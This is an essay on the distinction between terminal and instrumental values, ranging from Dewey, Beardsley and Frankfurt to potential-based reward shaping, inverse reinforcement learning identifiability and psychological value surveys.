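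Hurka thinks the choice between a strict definition of intrinsic goodness, like Moore's, and a looser one has no substantive implications, because anything we can say using one we can also say using the other. He considers the claim that pleasure is good only if a virtuous person feels it. If so, the pleasure itself can be intrinsically good on the looser definition but not on the strict one, because its goodness depends on a relation to virtue.

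But one of Hurka's own examples shows that it can matter whether something is a condition or a part. Some philosophers hold that what is good for a person is whatever he desires. If the good thing is the state in which a desire exists *and* is satisfied, people should form intense desires that nothing can frustrate, such as the desire that grass be green. Most defenders of the theory reject this advice. They say that the good thing is what the person desires, and that the desire is a condition of its value, not part of what has value. A person may then form new desires to help satisfy more fundamental ones, but the theory doesn't tell him what his fundamental desires should be.

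This suggests asking whether we have any reason to bring about a condition so that the value can exist. If we don't, as with the thirst and the desire about grass, it is a condition and not part of what is good. But having such a reason doesn't show that the condition is part of what is good. The friends have a reason to make their friendship happy because its happiness is part of what they value. The brother has a reason to protect the Earth partly because his sister needs it to live, which makes its survival a means. He would protect it even if he had no sister, so he also values it independently. To tell these cases apart, we have to ask what each person wants for its own sake, which is what the distinction between reasons and conditions was supposed to help us define.

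Dancy's distinction therefore explains why the black hole doesn't turn the sister's survival into a means, but it doesn't independently define a terminal value. It would be circular to define a terminal value as one whose conditions aren't part of the reason for it, and then use a list of terminal values to decide what is part of the reason.

A sceptic may doubt that there is a real line between reasons and conditions. When someone strikes a match, we call the striking the cause of the flame and treat the oxygen as a background condition. In a laboratory that normally contains no oxygen, we might say instead that a leak of oxygen caused the fire. What we call the cause depends partly on what we take for granted, and perhaps the same is true of reasons. If recoveries from pneumonia set off black holes every other week, a brother asked why he had given his sister penicillin might reply, "Because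 this time the Earth will be safe." That would explain why he went ahead this week and not last week, but it wouldn't mean that he gave her the penicillin for the sake of the Earth.

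## Arguments that ends depend on means

Some philosophers think that what we take for granted partly determines which of our wants we call ends, much as it partly determines which event we call the cause of a fire. On their view, a person's goals form a network in which any goal may serve others, and none is permanently the highest. This objection is more fundamental than the black hole case. The brother doesn't save his sister for the sake of the Earth, but his love for her may have grown out of the help she gave him when they were children, and it may now keep him going through hard times. If so, her life may be a means to something after all.

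### Dewey and the cost of roast pork

John Dewey made the best-known case for this view in *Theory of Valuation* (1939). Whatever we achieve, he pointed out, has effects of its own. A degree completes a student's years of study and is also a way into a profession. Dewey called this the continuum of ends and means, in which an end is the point where one stretch of planned activity stops and the next starts.

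Dewey also explained where ends come from, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey’s Moral Philosophy*. A newborn baby cries without any purpose. Once crying has brought food, the baby learns that crying brings relief and starts to cry in order to be fed. Its first end comes from noticing the consequences of something it was already doing. Adults revise their ends in a similar way. In the encyclopedia's example, a woman enjoys ice cream until she discovers that it gives her stomach aches. She considers giving it up or taking pills, but pills would be a nuisance, and lactose-free ice cream turns out to taste just as good. For Dewey, she now has a new end, not just a new way to reach the old one. Her judgement that lactose-free ice cream is better is a kind of prediction, roughly "try it, you'll like it", and she tests it by eating some.

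One of his illustrations comes from Charles Lamb's comic essay *Upon Roast Pig*. In it, people eat their meat raw for the first seventy thousand ages. Then a swineherd's son, playing with fire, burns down the family cottage with a litter of pigs inside. He touches one of the pigs, burns his fingers, and tastes roast pork when he puts them in his mouth to cool them. The neighbours start burning down their own houses whenever they want roast pork, until a wise man discovers that they can cook a pig without burning down a house.

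Dewey argued that if an end has its value whatever the means, the villagers did nothing absurd by burning houses to roast pork, since they got the pork they wanted. Their method looks ridiculous only when we weigh the pork against the houses lost and compare burning houses with other ways to cook. He added that anyone who remembered the needless loss would enjoy the meal less. People may enjoy roast pork directly, but he thought this gives us no ground for saying that it has an "intrinsic" value apart from the means of getting it.

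The joke works without that conclusion. Suppose that eating roast pork is worth 5 to a villager, losing a house is worth −100, and the trouble of using a gridiron is worth −1:

| | Pork | Cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn down the house | 5 | −100 | −95 |
| Use a gridiron | 5 | −1 | 4 |
| Eat no pork | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The loss of the house determines how the villager should cook the pork, but the pork is worth 5 either way. Even a fanatic who cared only about pork would use the gridiron, because the labour that goes into a house could rear many pigs. And if the memory of the burnt house spoils the meal, so that the villager gets only 2 from it, he still values the remaining enjoyment for its own sake.

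Dewey's thesis is more plausible as a claim about plans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that by "desire" he meant something closer to an intention, a purpose or even a plan. Nobody can judge a plan without knowing what carrying it out involves. But the woman with the stomach aches presumably wanted both a pleasant dessert and a comfortable stomach from the start, and changed only how she tried to get both. The encyclopedia entry *Value and Valuation* observes that Dewey attacked the distinction between means and ends while stressing goodness on the whole. Goodness on the whole depends on the means, but that leaves open what the end itself contributes.

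The continuum between ends and means doesn't make them interchangeable. A brother who gives his sister penicillin does so because he wants her to recover, but he doesn't want her to recover so that he can give her penicillin. Dewey liked cases in which the means become part of the end, as bricks become part of a house. But scaffolding is often just as necessary as bricks, and it doesn't become part of the house, because the builders take it down as soon as they can.

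These replies don't refute Dewey's point that people often find out what they want only by getting it. A man who has always wanted to be a lawyer may discover after a year that he doesn't like it, so he should treat any list of his terminal values as provisional. But on Dewey's account, we test a judgement about value by acting on it and seeing whether we value the consequences. If we valued those consequences only for what we expected them to lead to, we would have to wait for the next set before we had a result, and then for the next. So the test works only if we value some consequences for their own sake when they arrive, even if we may later change our minds.

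### Beardsley on values nobody could know

Monroe Beardsley went further than Dewey by denying that anything has terminal value, which he and his critics call "intrinsic value". In his 1965 article "Intrinsic Value", he saw no contradiction in an endless chain where everything owes its value to something else, though the regress argument rules out such a chain. He added that a value nobody could know about could play no part in our reasoning.

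Earl Conee answers these arguments in *Pleasure and intrinsic goodness* (1980) and returns to the subject in *Instrumental value without intrinsic value?* (1982). He first rejects a bad argument for his own side, that Beardsley is wrong by definition because "instrumentally valuable" simply means "leading to something of intrinsic value". Something can be good in itself but have such bad effects that it is worth nothing overall, and leading to such a thing isn't useful in any ordinary sense. A better definition is that a thing has instrumental value if it leads to something good overall, which leaves open whether anything must be good in itself.

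Beardsley's own example was good health. Healthy people can get on with what they are doing, while illness creates problems and makes them harder to solve. We can see this without first discovering that anything has intrinsic value, so he concluded that we can know health is instrumentally valuable in the same way.

Conee replies that this conflates two things we might know: that health generally helps people get what they seek, whether or not what they seek is good, and that health leads to something good overall. Beardsley's observations establish the first, which shows that we can know what works without knowing what is good. But in a world with nothing good in it, consulting an expert on painless suicide might help people get what they seek just as reliably. To know the second, we would need evidence that people's activities, or their freedom from problems, are worth having, and the example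 provides none.

Paul Taylor also thought a chain of means could go on without end. He imagined a world of practical people who value everything as a means to something else or as a part of it. They know how to get things done but have no reason to get one thing done rather than another. Conee objects that these people may judge things to be good as means, but their judgment doesn't make it true.

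A little algebra shows what is missing. Suppose that each event in an endless chain is worth exactly as much as the next one:

value of event 1 = value of event 2 = value of event 3 = …

The rule for how each event gets its value from the next doesn't determine whether the chain is worth anything. It holds whether the events are all worth 1, all worth 0 or all worth −7. Choosing 1 requires a reason that no link in the chain provides.

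Conee reaches a similar result by a different route, but first concedes that instrumental value doesn't always require something *good* in itself. The Dutch boy of legend who put his finger in the dike did something valuable even if nothing good came of it, because he prevented a catastrophe. (This doesn't help Beardsley much, since the catastrophe presumably had to be bad in itself or lead to something that was.) Conee therefore sets prevention aside and asks whether an event could help to produce something positively worthwhile in a world with nothing good in itself.

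Conee has us gather all the worthwhile effects in a world where nothing is good in itself into one collection. Since nothing there is good in itself, a member could add to the collection's worth only by causing something worthwhile. But that effect already belongs to the collection, so crediting its worth to the cause as well would count it twice. The collection therefore has no positive worth. Any event that is valuable as a means has to get its value from something in the collection, so no event is valuable as a means. Conee concludes that most of the things people mean by "instrumental value" can exist without anything good in itself, but that the kind in this argument cannot.

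The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a milder version of Beardsley's point, that the world may be so complicated that nothing has only intrinsic value, and everything good in itself is also good or bad for its effects. That is probably true, and it presupposes the distinction between being good in itself and being good for its effects. As for his stronger claim, even a proof that nothing has intrinsic value would leave open whether something *could* have it, and if something could, the concept would still make sense.

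Beardsley's worry about knowledge also has little bearing on the brother. To want his sister to live for her own sake, he has to want it for more than what it will lead to, but he doesn't have to know that her life has a special kind of goodness. This desire plays an obvious part in his reasoning, since it is why he looks for the penicillin.

### Ends that are useful to have

In "On the Usefulness of Final Ends" (1992), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt accepted that people have final ends and argued that having them is useful. We usually explain the value of a means by the value of its end. Frankfurt adds that the value of an end can also be explained by the value of the means. Someone who wanted nothing for its own sake would have no reason to do anything, and his life would be empty. A final end would give him something worth doing, and people value purposeful activity in itself. So when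 we decide what to care about, it makes sense to consider the life we would lead in pursuing it, as well as how good it would be to succeed.

In "Choosing Ends" (1994), David Schmidtz calls an end *maieutic*, from the Greek word for midwifery, if we achieve it by coming to have other ends. For example, someone who wants to settle on a career does so by coming to want to be a nurse. Someone who wants something to live for gets it by coming to care about something. The new end is final because the person pursues it for its own sake, even though they acquired it for a further purpose.

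It may seem that such an end is only a means in disguise. Take a widower who starts playing the cello because a friend has told him that he needs an interest. Suppose we measure how contented he is under three arrangements:

| | Contentment |
|---|---|
| He has no interest | 2 |
| He plays only to cheer himself up | 3 |
| He comes to care about playing well | 8 |

If he starts out wanting contentment, he has good reason to become someone who cares about playing well. But he gets the 8 only if he comes to care about it. If he stops every few bars to check whether the cello is still cheering him up, he gets the 3. The goal of playing well is useful to him because he doesn't treat it as a means to contentment.

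The argument that playing well must be a means confuses the player's desire to play well with playing well itself. The desire is useful, and he may have cultivated it for that reason, but what he wants is to play well. The evil demon's threat likewise made it useful to value him without making him good. Frankfurt's claim has the same structure. Final ends are useful because people want them for their own sakes, so their usefulness can't be what people want them for.

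The widower might sell the cello if it began to make him miserable. His contentment would then be a condition of his keeping the end, but Dancy's distinction between favouring and enabling applies here too. While he has that end, he still practises a difficult passage in order to play it well. He may also practise dutifully for years and never come to care about the cello, since, as Frankfurt stressed in other work, we can't love something just by deciding to. In that case the cello was only ever a means, even if he hoped it would become an end.

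Frankfurt's other claim, that purposeful activity is valuable in itself, does blur the line between means and ends, though harmlessly. A nurse may value her work partly because it helps people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions this possibility when it separates two kinds of instrumental value. A means may only reflect the value of what it leads to, as penicillin does, or being a means may give it some value in its own right, whatever the value of the result. If the nurse's work has the second kind of value, she wants it both as a means and for its own sake, which the distinction between means and ends allows.

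### Goals that support one another

The philosophers Paul Thagard and Elijah Millgram develop a more systematic version of the network in "Inference to the Best Plan" (1995) and "Deliberative Coherence" (1996). They think people usually adjust their actions and goals to each other until the whole set fits together, rather than starting with a settled list of goals and then looking for means.

On their theory, an action coheres with a goal it helps to achieve and with the other actions that help to achieve that goal. The more actions a goal requires, the weaker these links are. Two actions or goals are incoherent if it is difficult or impossible to have both. All these relations run both ways, so an available action supports a goal just as the goal supports the action. This is plausible because it makes little sense to adopt a goal that we can do nothing to further.

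Thagard and Millgram turned the theory into a computer program, DECO. It gives each action and goal a number between −1 and 1, starting close to 0. The program raises an item's number if items that support it have positive numbers, and lowers it if items that conflict with it have positive numbers. It repeats this until the numbers stop changing. The actions and goals with positive numbers then make up the plan.

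We can work through a small case by hand with a simpler measure, which Thagard and Karsten Verbeurgt published in 1998. A supporting link is satisfied if the person accepts both items or rejects both. A conflict is satisfied if he accepts one and rejects the other. The best plan is the one whose satisfied links and conflicts have the greatest total weight. Suppose the brother could help his sister recover by nursing her, a link with weight 3, and could improve his chances of a promotion by flying to a conference, also with weight 3. He can't do both, and this conflict has weight 4.

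| | Total from the links | Priority of the accepted goal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse her; she recovers | 3 + 3 + 4 = 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Fly; he gets the promotion | 3 + 3 + 4 = 10 | 1 | 11 |

The links alone give him no reason to prefer either plan. A link depends only on whether he puts two items on the same side, accepted or rejected. Swapping everything he accepts for everything he rejects leaves every link unchanged, so any plan is exactly as coherent as its opposite.

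Thagard and Millgram avoid this result by also giving *priority* to some goals, those a person wants for intrinsic reasons or for other reasons that don't come from coherence. DECO supports these goals with a special item whose value is always 1. In the table, her recovery gets an extra 2 and his promotion an extra 1, and this extra support decides the outcome. Intrinsic goals therefore keep a special weight in the theory, and without them it would give no basis for choosing between a plan and its reverse.

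A goal can have some priority and still be left out of the better plan, as the promotion is. But leaving it out doesn't mean that the brother has stopped wanting it, since he would be pleased if his employer promoted him anyway. The network revises his choice of what to pursue, and Dewey's arguments mostly concern that kind of choice too.

Could a bolder theory drop the priorities and let goals support one another in a circle? Suppose that a man wants health only so that he can earn money, and money only to pay for his health, and that each passes on half its value to the other. Then

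health = ½ × money, and money = ½ × health

The only solution is 0 for both. Now suppose that he also wants health for its own sake, to the amount of 3:

health = 3 + ½ × money, and money = ½ × health

The solution is 4 for health and 2 for money. Mutual support has increased the value of health, because good health now earns money that pays for health later, but it had nothing to increase until he wanted health for itself. (If each passed on *all* its value, any number would do in the first case, as in Beardsley's chain.)

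A defender of circles may answer that value doesn't pass along the links. Work, friendship and family life may support each other so well that together they make a good life, though none would be worth much alone. That could be true, but the combination would then be an organic unity in Moore's sense, and the man would want that whole life for its own sake. He would still have a terminal value, though a much larger one than we expected.

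### Goals compared with genes

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, has instead proposed that ends are simply the goals that came first. He compares goals to genes, and says that no genes are terminal, or passed on for their own sake. Some genes evolved early, later ones came to depend on them, and replacing the early ones would now break too much. This is why the genes for chlorophyll in plants hardly ever change. Someone who treated them as terminal, and other genes as instrumental because they help the plant reproduce, would still make good predictions, since other genes do evolve in ways that help to pass on the chlorophyll genes.

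He thinks human values grow in the same way. We start with a few early values and develop strategies for satisfying them. Those strategies become values themselves, and we develop further strategies to satisfy them. We can then describe which goals have power over others and which are easy to replace, without calling any of them terminal by nature. He suspects the concept of a terminal goal mainly describes people who have reshaped their goals to fit it.

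Ngo wants this to change how we think about the future. In a common picture, which he associates with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an agent first gathers resources and later uses them for whatever it values. Ngo thinks an agent also forms its values as it gathers resources, and that a person's goals should bargain with each other to develop compromise goals that keep the most important parts of each.

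One of several objections from readers was that natural selection acting on a species doesn't favour any particular cargo. Individual genes are better candidates for "terminal" status, because selection tends to preserve whatever variant increases its own frequency. This objection spoils the analogy, but human values might still grow in layers as Ngo describes.

A better objection is that instrumental goals, such as the wish to give penicillin, depend on beliefs, and terminal goals don't. A man who eats spinach only for his health has to believe that it is healthy, and if he is wrong, his goal is a mistake. Liking the taste doesn't require that belief, so it can't be mistaken in that way. The brother's decision also depends on his beliefs, but he would have something to regret, unlike the man who gives up spinach.

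Ngo could answer that people often keep up a practice after losing the belief behind it. Dewey explained such cases well. A society may start to avoid a food because its people once suffered a disaster after eating it and concluded that the gods were angry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the habit may last long after everyone has forgotten the reason. But a habit isn't yet a value. One person may still feel sick at the thought of the food and be glad to lose the feeling, while another comes to treasure the custom. A strategy may have "hardened" in both people, but only the second wants the custom for its own sake. We would need evidence from psychology to find out which has happened in a given person.

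Another reader pointed out that many people never come to love their jobs. Someone may go to the office for thirty years and leave on the first day she can afford to, so a strategy doesn't always become a value. A value also doesn't always start as a strategy, since some people fall in love with an activity the first time they try it, having had no practical reason to try it. Ngo may reply that he is describing only a common process, and it probably is common. But the office worker's goal is plainly instrumental, and his account has to allow for goals like hers. A further reader remarked that Ngo's account, by starting with early values and the strategies for satisfying them, already seems to use the distinction it was meant to replace.

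Readers also disagreed about whether anyone should welcome the process. One compared a mind to a company whose founders hire staff, who hire more staff, until the staff's wishes override the founders' own. If the founders could press a button that ensured the company's money would eventually go to its original purposes, without giving anything up, shouldn't they press it? Another reader argued that each new goal is bad for the existing ones because it competes with them. Ngo replied that a new goal is no more purely bad for existing goals than a new employee is for existing employees. That is a fair answer when the old goals need the help, but it gives a person no reason to acquire a new goal when they could do the work directly without one.

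### Origin, usefulness and object

A case from John Stuart Mill's *Utilitarianism* shows what these disputes have in common. Mill observed that people first want money for the things it buys, but some come to want to have it more than they want to spend it. Three facts about such a miser are easy to confuse. His love of money *originated* in money's usefulness for buying things. The love may itself be *useful*, if it keeps him hard at work, or harmful, if it keeps him from seeing a doctor. The *object* of his love is the money, which he wants for its own sake.

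How a goal began, what effects it has, and whether it is wanted for its own sake can each vary while the others stay the same. A professional footballer may have loved the game as a boy and now play only for the wages, so playing began as an end and has become a means. A miser whose love of money does him nothing but harm can want money for its own sake as much as one who benefits from it.

Only the third fact bears on whether a value is terminal. Dewey's crying baby and Ngo's hardened strategies show how ends originate, while Frankfurt and Schmidtz explain why it is useful to have certain ends. The brother may love his sister because she once looked after him, or because natural selection favoured people who care about their siblings. His love may also give him a reason to get up in the morning. But he doesn't want her to live in order to repay her, spread his genes or have a reason to get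 up, and he would still want her to live if someone convinced him that all three explanations were true.

This also explains why the distinction between means and ends still holds in a network where no goal stays permanently at the top. An end may be recent and open to revision, and a person may want it only for part of his life. The miser saved at twenty as a means to other things, but by sixty he wants the savings for themselves. People also often want something as both a means and an end at the same time. One of Ngo's readers said she could trace most of her actions back to a wish to understand things or to find beauty, for which she had no further reason, but that she wanted writing both for itself and as a way to reach those ends.

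## How to find out which values are terminal

It is less clear how Ngo's reader could know that she wants writing partly for itself, or how anyone else could check it.

One test is to change what the writer believes about the consequences of writing and see whether she still wants to write. The test should take away expected benefits without adding harms. Otherwise, the brother's decision to save his sister would fail once he hears about the black hole, just as his wish to give penicillin fails. Suppose the writer becomes convinced that nobody will pay for her work and that it won't clarify her thoughts. If she still wants to write, she probably values it for its own sake.

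The test can fail in two ways. She may keep writing because of a benefit nobody thought to remove, such as relief from loneliness. She may also stop even though she valued writing for its own sake, because the change removed something that value depended on. If she became convinced nobody would ever read her stories, she might no longer care to tell them, even if she had never wanted readers as a further reward.

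We usually can't change people's beliefs at will, so we ask them hypothetical questions. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* recommends questions of the form "Would you do X if Y?" For example, we can ask someone who wants to ban guns in order to reduce crime whether she would want less crime if it made nobody safer or happier. Presumably she wouldn't, so she values reducing crime for the sake of people's lives and happiness. If her opponent appeals to freedom, we have to ask whether he wants freedom for itself or for what people can do with it.

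Yudkowsky warns that it is difficult to find out which values are terminal. Someone who believes both "We should ban guns" and "We should save lives" doesn't feel a difference between them like the one between seeing and hearing. People can't list all the connections between their values, and they probably don't store the whole history of how those values arose. He compares trying to recover this information to archaeology, and adds that badly chosen dilemmas can mislead us. For example, someone who says she would want less crime even if nobody were safer may have failed to imagine that situation.

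A value's origin doesn't determine whether it is terminal, so the writer only has to know what she wants now. But if she has forgotten a practical reason she once had for writing, she can't tell by introspection whether her wish to write depends on it. Better evidence wouldn't rely on what people say about themselves, and the obvious candidate is what they choose.

### Two descriptions of the same walk

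Suppose a hiker walks through a wood and then up to a summit. She could have spent the afternoon at home, which is worth 0.2 to her. Here are two descriptions of what she wants:

| | Value of the wood | Value of the summit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wood is only a means | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The wood is partly an end | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Both descriptions imply that she will go for the walk, so the fact that she goes doesn't tell us which is true.

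Researchers in reinforcement learning have shown that this ambiguity is very general. In their models, an agent moves from one *state* to another and receives a *reward* for each move, a number that measures how good the move is. A *policy* is a rule for what to do in each state, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward. In this total, a reward that comes t moves later is multiplied by g^t, where g is a *discount factor* between 0 and 1. If g is 1, later rewards count as much as immediate ones.

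Designers often add bonuses for progress so that the agent learns faster, but a bonus may change what it learns to do. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a kind of bonus that doesn't, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999). Give every state any number you like, its *potential* F, and change the rewards as follows:

new reward = old reward + g × F(next state) − F(present state)

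To see why this is harmless, add up the bonuses along a path from state s0 through s1 and s2 to sn, discounting each as usual:

[g × F(s1) − F(s0)] + g × [g × F(s2) − F(s1)] + … = g^n × F(sn) − F(s0)

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The last term is 0 if the path ends in a state with potential 0, and it shrinks to 0 if the path never ends and g is below 1. In both cases only −F(s0) is left. Every policy that starts from s0 therefore gains or loses the same amount, and their ranking stays the same.

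For the hiker, let g be 1, and let the potential be 0.5 in the wood and 0 at her home and the summit. Entering the wood then brings 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, and going on to the summit brings 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5. This turns the first description in the table into the second. Her choices between policies can't show whether she enjoys the wood, because the theorem lets us move value between the end and the means.

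The subtraction is essential. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, also called *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give the example of a cyclist who loses 1 for each move and gets 100 for reaching a goal. If we add 3 for every move towards the goal, the cyclist loses 2 and gains 3 by moving forward and then back, so it does better by repeating this for ever than by reaching the goal. This happened in an experiment with a simulated bicycle, which learned to circle its starting point at a distance of 20 to 50 metres. With potentials, the cyclist would lose the 3 again on the way back. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, unless we assume more about the environment, any change other than using potentials or multiplying all rewards by a positive number can make the agent choose badly.

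Watching the hiker while she is still learning her way around might not show which of her values are terminal. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora compares a learner that receives these bonuses with one that receives none but starts with different estimates of how well its actions will turn out. If those starting estimates match the potentials, both learners revise their estimates in the same way throughout. For a broad class of policies, nobody could tell the two apart by their behaviour, even though the bonuses change the first learner's rewards and the starting estimates change only the second's expectations.

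### Stopping after the first step

Suppose a landslide has closed the path beyond the wood. The hiker knows this before she sets out, and she can either walk through the wood and go home or stay at home. If she valued the wood only as a means, the walk is now worth 0 and she will stay at home, which is worth 0.2. If the wood itself is worth 0.5 to her, she will go.

This turns Moore's isolation test into a choice, except that we remove only what the wood leads to. The landslide also breaks the theorem's condition that, when g is 1, the potential must be 0 wherever the process ends. The walk now ends in the wood, so we can no longer give the wood a potential of 0.5.

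Someone could still defend the second description by claiming that the wood is worth 0.5 to the hiker, but that going home without reaching the summit is worth −0.5. The total is then 0, and she stays at home as if the wood were only a means. The formula produces exactly this −0.5 if we treat going home as a separate move to an end state with potential 0. The claim isn't absurd either, since hikers do feel disappointed when they have to turn back.

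A cable car to the summit would help show whether she values the wood for itself. If the wood is only a means, riding up is as good as walking, ignoring the effort and the fare. If the wood and the summit are worth 0.5 each, she will prefer to walk, whatever she feels about turning back. To explain why she is indifferent, the defender would also have to say that the summit is worth 0.5 more to people who arrive by cable car. No choice forces him to stop adding values, but each new one only cancels the last. The tests work if we again assume separability, this time for the stages of a walk, so that a place is worth the same to her however she reached it and wherever she goes next.

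### What choices reveal, and on what conditions

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) considers agents that usually choose better actions but sometimes choose worse ones. Even if we know exactly how often such an agent takes each action in each state, we can assign any long-run value to each state and find rewards that fit the agent's behaviour. For example, with 10 states and 3 actions, there are 30 rewards to find. The three probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the agent's behaviour gives us only 20 independent numbers. That leaves 10 numbers undetermined, one for each state.

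Observing the same agent with two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, can remove this ambiguity. We then know the rewards except for a constant added to all of them. Suppose the hiker becomes impatient and counts the summit at half its value but the wood in full. The walk is then worth 0.5 if the wood is only a means and 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 if it is partly an end. If she could instead spend an afternoon at home worth 0.6, she would go on the walk only if she values the wood for its own sake. When she was patient, she would have gone in either case. Two observations aren't always enough, and *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the exact condition under which they are. If the environment stays the same, the ambiguity remains, as *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026)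 confirms for a more general class of states and actions.

A new environment helps, even though the 1999 theorem holds in every environment, because potentials attach value to moves from one particular state to another. Cao and colleagues let a reward depend only on the current state and the action. To imitate a potential, such a reward would have to include the average potential of the states the action may lead to, and this average changes with the environment. The result therefore assumes that the agent has the same rewards in both environments. That is reasonable for a hiker who visits two woods, but less so for someone who has just changed careers, since her terminal values may have changed too.

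Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest route to a square x, often passing through another square, y. Only x may be rewarding, or y may be too, though less so. An experimenter can find out which by moving the walls. When x is at least eleven steps away and y at most four, the agent goes to y instead, so y must be rewarding in itself.

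An experimenter who can arrange any environment needs few experiments. To find the best state, the experimenter has the agent choose between many pairs of states at once. Each experiment halves the number of candidates, so ten are enough to find the best of 1,024. The experimenter finds the worst state in the same way, then offers the agent a choice between each remaining state and a gamble on the best and the worst. The odds at which the agent switches show how good that state is. But the agent has to choose perfectly, and no psychologist has this much control over a person's life. Amin and Singh also simulated mazes of 100 squares in which one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. With a single maze, even the best of the standard methods they tried had an average maximum error of more than 5.

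Another approach is to ask people to compare stretches of experience. According to *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022), comparisons between complete paths don't rule out potentials. But if people also compare parts of paths, including a single step against nothing, their answers can determine the reward of every possible step. Our landslide case makes this kind of comparison, between the wood and nothing.

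This result depends on how people make mistakes. In the model, the probability that the hiker prefers the wood to nothing is e^r / (e^r + 1), where r is the value of the wood. She chooses it half the time if r is 0 and about 62 per cent of the time if r is 0.5. The frequency of her mistakes therefore shows how much she cares, if we can ask her as often as we like. If she never made mistakes, we would learn the order of her preferences but not their strength.

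### When people look ahead

The result also assumes that people judge a stretch of experience only by what happens in it, which they often don't. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream while an AI assistant watches. If she likes vegetables, the assistant should cook them more often, but if she dislikes them and eats them for her health, it should look for healthier ice cream.

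Marklund and colleagues prove that a common method of learning from choices can completely confuse terminal and instrumental value. The method assumes that people choosing between single steps from the same state ignore what they expect to happen afterwards. If people do consider it, then with unlimited data and enough comparisons to connect all the states, the method records the total value of each state as the reward for being there. For example, a hiker who doesn't care about the wood but expects to go on to the summit will favour entering the wood as strongly as if being there were itself worth 1, so the method records a reward of 1 for the wood.

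Even a small error of this kind can matter. In a simplified version of their example, an agent waits in a neutral state for 100 moves on average, then passes through a means worth −1 to reach an end worth 20, and returns to the neutral state. A full cycle takes about 102 moves and brings 19, or about 0.19 per move. If we mistakenly give the means a reward of 1, the cycle seems to bring about 0.21 per move, while staying at the means seems to bring 1 per move. The agent therefore stays there and actually gets −1 per move. Something similar happened when researchers trained a program to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* with rewards learned from people. The player has to use a ladder to reach a key, but the program stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

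*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) proposes a remedy. It treats a person's judgement of a stretch of experience as the sum of the rewards in it and an estimate of what will follow from its final state. If two stretches end in the same state, the estimate is the same for both, so any preference between them must come from the rewards in them. The cable car example works because both ways up finish at the summit. A chess player comparing parts of games will usually prefer those in which the opponent loses a queen. With this model, we can discover that the player only wants to win and regards capturing the queen as a way to do it.

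The method doesn't require the person's beliefs to be true. A chess player who overestimates the queen will make poor choices, but she is wrong about what will follow, not about the rewards. The method does require that some set of rewards fits the person's preferences over entire futures, and that she judges each stretch by the future she imagines after it. These are strong assumptions about a person whose ends we don't know yet. If they hold, her choices can help us distinguish means from ends, as long as we separate the two instead of offering the same means followed by the same end in every option.

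### Asking people to rank their values

Psychologists have mostly used questionnaires. The best known is the Rokeach Value Survey, which the American psychologist Milton Rokeach presented in *The Nature of Human Values* (1973). It lists 18 terminal values, such as freedom, wisdom and a comfortable life, and 18 instrumental values, such as honesty, courage and self-control. Respondents rank the values in each list by their importance as guiding principles in their lives.

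Rokeach decided in advance which values belonged on which list. By a terminal value he meant a desirable end-state of existence, and by an instrumental value a preferable way of behaving, or a means to such an end-state. His lists don't separate what people want for its own sake from what they want for its effects. He put courage on the instrumental list, although Aristotle thought we would choose every virtue even if nothing came of it, and freedom on the terminal list, although Moore thought it good only as a means. A respondent who ranks freedom first may agree with Moore, since the survey doesn't record why freedom matters to her. The psychologists Keith Gibbins and Iain Walker (1993) also doubted that Rokeach had good criteria for reducing several hundred suggested values to 36, and that people who rank the same word mean the same thing by it.

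Shalom Schwartz and Wolfgang Bilsky (1987) investigated whether people treat terminal and instrumental values differently, using importance ratings of Rokeach's values from 455 people in Israel and 331 in Germany. They drew a map on which two values lie close together if people who rate one highly tend to rate the other highly too. Terminal and instrumental values occupied separate regions in both countries, which seemed to support Rokeach's distinction. But the respondents had seen the two kinds in separate lists, and this alone might have led them to rate the two kinds differently.

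Schwartz's larger study (1992) used 56 values and about 9,000 respondents, in 40 samples from 20 countries. He again listed the terminal values as nouns and the instrumental values as adjectives, but this time he found no general separation between them, and he stopped using the distinction. The values instead clustered by the kind of motive behind them, such as security, achievement or concern for others.

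This is good evidence against Rokeach's two lists as a guide to how people's priorities vary, but much weaker evidence about which values are means and which are ends. People's ratings of a means and its end are usually correlated. For example, people who care a lot about health will probably also care about exercise, so the two would be neighbours on Schwartz's map even if everyone exercised only to be healthy.

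### Means that people come to value for themselves

In 1937 the American psychologist Gordon Allport argued that motives can become independent of the needs that first produced them, which he called *functional autonomy*. In one of his examples, a man who went to sea to earn a living may still long for the sea after getting rich in another trade. Allport also cited an experiment in which rats scratched their ears to remove an irritating substance and kept scratching more than other rats long after the irritation had gone. The sailor is a better example because he misses the sea, while the rats may have acquired only a habit.

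Arie Kruglanski and colleagues (2018) offer a more detailed theory, called *means-ends fusion*. They argue that people pursue an activity for its own sake to the extent that they experience the activity and its goal as one thing. This should happen more easily if the two often occur together, if the activity serves only that goal, and if the goal follows quickly. Kaitlin Woolley and Ayelet Fishbach, who helped develop the theory, tested the last prediction in five studies published the same year. In one of them, people searched for differences between two pictures and expected a bonus either straight away or a month later. Once the bonus was no longer on offer, the share of people who chose to continue was almost 20 per cent higher in the group that had expected it straight away.

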